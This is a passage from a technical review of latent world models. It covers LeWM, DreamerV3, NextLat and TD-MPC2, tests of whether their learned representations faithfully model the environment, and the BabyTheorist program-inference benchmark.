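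Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, used this approach to train a small JEPA called LeWM on recorded images and actions. Its full loss is

L = L_pred + λ · SIGReg(Z)

where λ is a weight and Z is a batch of representations. SIGReg projects the batch onto 1,024 random directions and measures how far the values along each direction are from a bell curve. To plan, LeWM receives an image of the goal, predicts where many sequences of actions would lead, and picks the one that ends closest to the goal's representation.

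Maes and colleagues report that LeWM's success rate was 18% higher than that of an earlier JEPA trained from pixels on Push-T, a task in which an agent pushes a block into position. LeWM also planned up to 48 times faster than a system built on a large pre-trained image encoder. It did worse than both systems on the simplest task, moving between two rooms, perhaps because that world has too few dimensions to fill a high-dimensional bell curve. In Push-T, linear probes recovered the block's position with a correlation of 0.99 and its angle with 0.90. LeWM's prediction error rose sharply when an object teleported, but not significantly when an object changed colour.

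The approach also works at a much larger scale. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), V-JEPA 2 trained on over a million hours of internet video and reached 77.3% accuracy on a test of recognising motion. After further training on 62 hours of robot video, it could plan how to grasp and move objects in new environments when given intermediate goals (*V-JEPA 2*, 2025).

### Keeping the observations in the loss

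Danijar Hafner and colleagues' Dreamer systems learn a simulator and let an agent practise inside it. DreamerV3 has a memory, hₜ, and a set of random variables, zₜ. One part of the network estimates zₜ from the memory and the current image, and another predicts it from the memory alone. Leaving out the weights and some refinements, the simulator's loss is

L = −log p(xₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − log p(rₜ | hₜ, zₜ) + KL( q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ) ‖ p(zₜ | hₜ) )

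The first term is low if the representation contains enough information to reconstruct the image xₜ, and the second if it contains enough to predict the reward rₜ. The third measures how much the prediction made without the image differs from the estimate made with it. A constant representation would make the third term zero, but the total loss would be high because the network couldn't reconstruct the images from it. The disadvantage is that the network has to account for every pixel again. DreamerV3's best-known result is learning to collect diamonds in the game Minecraft without human demonstrations.

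Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, apply the idea to language models. Let hₜ now be a transformer's last-layer representation after t tokens. Their method, NextLat, adds a small network that predicts hₜ₊₁ from hₜ and the next token. Looking one step ahead, the loss is

L = L_next-token + λ₁ · D(hₜ₊₁, ĥₜ₊₁) + λ₂ · KL( p(· | hₜ₊₁) ‖ p(· | ĥₜ₊₁) )

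where ĥₜ₊₁ is the prediction and D is a measure of distance. The last term compares the token probabilities that the two representations imply. Collapse would ruin next-token prediction, so the first term guards against it. As a further precaution, training treats hₜ₊₁ as a fixed target, so the network cannot lower the loss by making the target easier to predict.

This matters for pasts such as "10" and "01" in the 0-1-random source, which give the same odds on the next bit but different odds on the bits after it. A transformer trained only on next-token prediction could represent both pasts the same way. One trained with NextLat has to represent them differently, because the two pasts need different representations once another 0 arrives, and the small network can't predict both from the same input.

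Teoh and colleagues prove that if both kinds of prediction are perfect, hₜ contains all the information from the past that is relevant to predicting the future. They call any such summary a belief state, so their term covers more than probability distributions over latent states. A complete copy of the past would qualify, so the theorem does not guarantee a compact summary.

They tested NextLat on the Manhattan taxi data that Vafa and colleagues had used to expose incoherent street maps, and compared it with a network trained to predict several tokens ahead:

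| Training | Valid routes for new trips | Same continuation from the same junction | Effective dimensions used | Valid routes after detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 97.0% | 65% | 160 | 85% |
| Several tokens | 98.1% | 64% | 58 | 95% |
| NextLat | 98.7% | 71% | 53 | 95% |

NextLat did best overall, but predicting several tokens improved performance on detours just as much. When two journeys had reached the same junction and had the same destination, NextLat still treated them differently 29% of the time. On an arithmetic puzzle, it solved 55% of problems when trained to look one step ahead, compared with 39% for the network that predicted extra tokens. With eight steps, the scores were 59% and 57%. In language models with 1.3 billion parameters, NextLat raised average accuracy on a set of benchmarks only from 58.8% to 59.2% and made next-token prediction slightly worse.

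NextLat had a more striking result on a task that required tracking how five items were rearranged. Transformers trained on sequences of 12 steps failed on sequences of 36. But the small network that NextLat had trained to predict the next representation was over 95% accurate at 36 steps when it ran on its own. It had apparently learned an update rule that it could keep applying, which comes closer to showing mechanism recovery than an accurate probe would. Teoh and colleagues did not study the structure of the representations.

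### A learner can choose what is easy to predict

A network that predicts pixels has a fixed target. A JEPA's encoder produces both the input to the prediction and its target, so training can also lower the loss by making the encoder discard whatever is hard to predict. The loss terms that prevent collapse require the representation to vary across inputs, but they don't determine which properties of the input it should encode.

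Suppose every video has a clock in one corner and the encoder outputs a single number. If the encoder tracked the clock and ignored the rest of the scene, each representation would be perfectly predictable from the previous one. The encoder could also stretch the scale of the clock readings to give its outputs a bell-shaped distribution, and both parts of LeWM's loss would then be as low as possible. An encoder with more outputs would have to include more of the scene, but not necessarily the parts that matter.

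*Is Forward Prediction Enough?* (2026) reports that probes could hardly recover an important variable, the rotation of a robot's hand, from LeWM's representation. The correlation was at most 0.11, compared with 0.98 for a version whose training tied the representation to the robot's physical state. The network could therefore learn the rotation, but training it to predict the next representation was not enough to make it do so in a form the probes could read.

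DreamerV3 and NextLat can discard less information because they are also trained to predict images, rewards or tokens. But this ties their representations to the observations rather than the source, so either method could still represent coin machine B as a single fair coin. Inferring the process therefore still requires the conditions that make it identifiable, even with a different training target.

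### Two conditions for a faithful model

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, tested how well such representations match a known source. By a latent world model, they mean an encoder together with a rule for how actions change its representation. They call it faithful if, once it has seen enough observations, it meets two conditions:

- **The dynamics agree.** Predicting the next representation gives the same result as letting the environment change and then encoding what happens.
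- **The representation determines the state.** If two situations have the same representation, they also have the same true state.

The clock encoder meets the first condition but not the second. An encoder that stored the last few images might meet the second, but the predictor might not be able to work out the next images. Any one-to-one relabelling of the states can meet both conditions, so a faithful model does not need to use the same variables as the source.

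They measure the first condition with latent rollout consistency. The model encodes the start of an episode, receives the recorded actions, and runs on its own predictions for H steps. Its final prediction is then compared, over 1,000 episodes, with the representation of what actually happened:

LRC(H) = R²( actual representation at step H, predicted representation at step H )

A perfect model scores 100%, and always predicting the average scores 0%. Since a model can score well by ignoring most of the world, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also use nonlinear probes to check how much of the true state its representation contains. The probes aren't enough on their own either. In their experiment, adding noise to the transitions of a perfect simulator made planning with it worse, but probes still recovered its state perfectly.

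### Good control with poor predictions

They tested three systems. DreamerV3 learns from images and rewards. TD-MPC2 does not reconstruct images but learns to predict rewards and the long-term value of its situation. LeWM uses neither reconstruction nor rewards. The tasks were swinging up a pendulum, balancing a pole on a moving cart (CartPole), and reaching a target with a two-jointed arm (Reacher). Some versions of each system received the true physical state, and others received pixels.

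For CartPole, they also trained versions that received the true velocities along with the pixels. The table shows consistency after ten steps and the error of velocity probes, as a percentage of the error of a control trained on shuffled answers.

| System | Consistency: true state | Consistency: pixels | Consistency: pixels and velocity | Velocity error: true state | Velocity error: pixels | Velocity error: pixels and velocity |
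|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 95.2% | 63.8% | 37.9% | 2.3% | 9.5% | 8.1% |
| TD-MPC2 | 97.4% | 29.6% | 80.8% | 1.2% | 11.5% | 1.9% |
| LeWM | 100.0% | 96.7% | 99.6% | 0.7% | 10.2% | 1.3% |

All three systems represented velocity much less accurately when they learned from pixels. A network has to compare images to estimate speed, which turns small errors in position into large errors in speed. If two positions measured 0.02 seconds apart each have an independent error of 1 mm, the estimated speed has an error of about 7 cm per second. Supplying the velocities helped TD-MPC2 and LeWM but not DreamerV3, possibly because DreamerV3 used them to estimate its current representation but not to predict the next one.

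LeWM's results illustrate why consistency alone is not enough. A version that received only one image at a time represented velocity with an error of 130%, worse than the shuffled control. Its consistency after ten steps was still 79%, so it predicted its own representation fairly well even though that representation lacked a crucial part of the state.

LeWM could also fail when the input included velocities. In another CartPole test, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider scrambled the true state with up to three layers of reversible calculations, which preserve all the information. LeWM solved the task with no layers or one layer, but failed with two or three. Having the full state in the input is therefore not enough if the network can't find a form in which the state's changes are easy to learn.

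Models that earned high rewards often predicted poorly. One version of TD-MPC2, which received single images and the true velocities, earned a reward of 865 on CartPole, almost as much as the 878 TD-MPC2 earned when given the true states. Its consistency after 30 steps, less than a second of simulated time, was only 5%. To find out how it earned such a high reward despite this, the researchers removed the parts of TD-MPC2 that predict rewards and values and choose actions, and planned with its transition rule alone.

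Planning far enough ahead recovered the original reward of about 900 with models trained on true states, but reached only about 550 on the pendulum and 400 on CartPole with models trained on pixels. The removed parts had been compensating for an inaccurate transition rule. Some of the loss may come from the test, because the planner used a probe to convert predicted representations into physical states, and probes can become unreliable when predictions drift. Models trained on pixels still solved Reacher, where looking one step ahead is enough.

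In a larger TD-MPC2 model trained on 30 tasks, reward and consistency after 30 steps had a rank correlation of −0.11 across tasks, which is indistinguishable from zero. On several walking tasks, the model earned nearly perfect rewards with almost no consistency, even though it received physical states rather than pixels. Thirty tasks are too few to rule out a weak positive correlation of up to roughly 0.3. The comparison is also between tasks, so better predictions could still help within a task. Inaccurate transitions do reduce the reward when a planner relies only on the model.

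On CartPole, LeWM trained on true states had a consistency of 99.9% after 30 steps, represented velocity accurately, and earned a reward of 757 by planning with its model. The abstract's claim that none of the systems solves its task by faithfully modelling the environment is therefore too strong. But this version of LeWM was given the state that a system normally has to infer, and the version trained on pixels earned only 151.

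### Does an explicit program help?

*BabyTheorist* (Baek, Baek and colleagues, 2026) tests a different kind of hidden structure. Each observation is a pair of small coloured grids that shows a grid before and after a hidden program changes it. A program might rotate a shape and then move it up. During training, a learner sees 250,000 such pairs per level without being told which pairs share a program. In each test task, the learner gets two to five pairs made by one program and must apply that program to a new grid.

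There are eight levels with increasingly long programs, and a learner needs 80% accuracy to move on. Its score is the sum of its percentages on the levels it attempts, so the maximum is 800. The Single modes have one object in each grid, and the Multi modes have two or three.

| Learner | How it represents the program | Single-A | Single-B | Multi-A | Multi-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Not explicitly | 6.7 | 7.3 | 7.7 | 9.3 |
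| Cont-Mono | One vector | 15.9 | 16.7 | 10.5 | 5.6 |
| Cont-Mono-Opt | One vector, adjusted to fit the examples | 16.8 | 17.9 | 8.7 | 5.6 |
| Cont-Mono-OC | One vector per object | – | – | 3.2 | 10.7 |
| Disc-Mono | One symbol | 52.5 | 54.5 | 16.1 | 8.5 |
| NEO | A sequence of symbols | 136.8 | 137.7 | 36.7 | 22.6 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Not explicitly | 59 | 52 | 15 | 15 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | Not explicitly | 8 | 8 | 4 | 6 |

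NEO, from the same research group, learns a vocabulary of operations and looks for a short sequence of them that turns the first grid into the second. It was the only learner to reach Level 2, and only in the Single modes. On Level 1 of those modes, the transformer reproduced all the examples in 99.95% of tasks but got the new grid right in only 7%. NEO reproduced all the examples in 87% of tasks and got the new grid right in 92% of those. In the Multi modes, it often applied the right operation to the wrong object.

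The comparison favours NEO in two ways. First, the data come from sequences of reusable operations, which is the structure NEO assumes. Second, at test time the transformer adjusts some of its weights to fit the examples, which makes memorising them easy, whereas NEO infers a program from each example and checks it against the others. The scores therefore reflect the inference method as well as the representation.

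Language models can also do well without having an explicit program built into them. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that received no training on these grids, solved 51% and 52% of Level 1 tasks in the two Multi modes, compared with NEO's 37% and 23%. It may have worked out a program in words before answering, so this result does not show that programs are unnecessary.

Baek and colleagues gave another learner the true operations and the means to carry them out. It completed all eight levels of Single-A but failed Level 1 of Multi-B. Discovering the operations seems to be a large part of the difficulty in simple scenes, but choosing and combining them is still hard in complex ones.

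### Should a model keep the whole state?

Supporters of prediction in a learned space can object that a faithful model, as Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider define it, keeps too much information. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, argues that a world model need not capture every aspect of its environment, just as a weather model represents only what matters for forecasting. On this view, a JEPA is meant to discard details such as the state of every leaf. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider deliberately require the full state so that one model can serve any task in the environment.

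The objection is a good reason to relax their second condition, but it does not excuse every failure. Two poles at the same angle need different pushes if they are falling in opposite directions, so a controller has to take velocity into account. A model that discards some details should still predict the rest accurately. Whether a detail matters also depends on the task. LeWM's weak response to colour changes is harmless when it has to push the only block, but a robot told to fetch the red block needs to know which one is red.

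A system built for a single fixed task may not need accurate long-range predictions. TD-MPC2 could predict a few steps ahead and rely on its learned value estimate beyond that. This doesn't contradict the general-agents theorem of Richens and colleagues, which applies to agents that can achieve a wide range of goals.

Klindt and colleagues give the strongest formal defence, proving that recovering the latent variables linearly is enough to plan optimally in the learned space. For example, if the representation is a rotated copy of the true state, distances are the same in both, so the same plan ends closest to the goal in both. *DSReg* (2026) points out that each learned variable may still mix several true ones. *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) gives further assumptions under which a JEPA that uses actions can separate them.

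These guarantees depend on conditions that real training may not meet. Das and Chaudhari (2026) found in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* that LeJEPA's representations do not reach the Gaussian target. The part of the loss that pulls related representations together makes their length depend on their direction, but the two are independent in the target distribution. With a looser target, Das and Chaudhari matched LeJEPA's accuracy on a standard image benchmark in 4.7 times fewer passes through the data. LeJEPA's practical success therefore does not show that the theorem's conditions hold.

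There is also evidence that predicting representations helps networks learn what matters for action. The survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) cites a probing study of video models which found that prediction, not reconstruction, made their representations informative about actions. V-JEPA 2's success with robots also supports this, and its training data were far more varied than those in the CartPole tests. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider describe their results as counterexamples to the assumption that good control implies an accurate model, not as proof that all such models fail.
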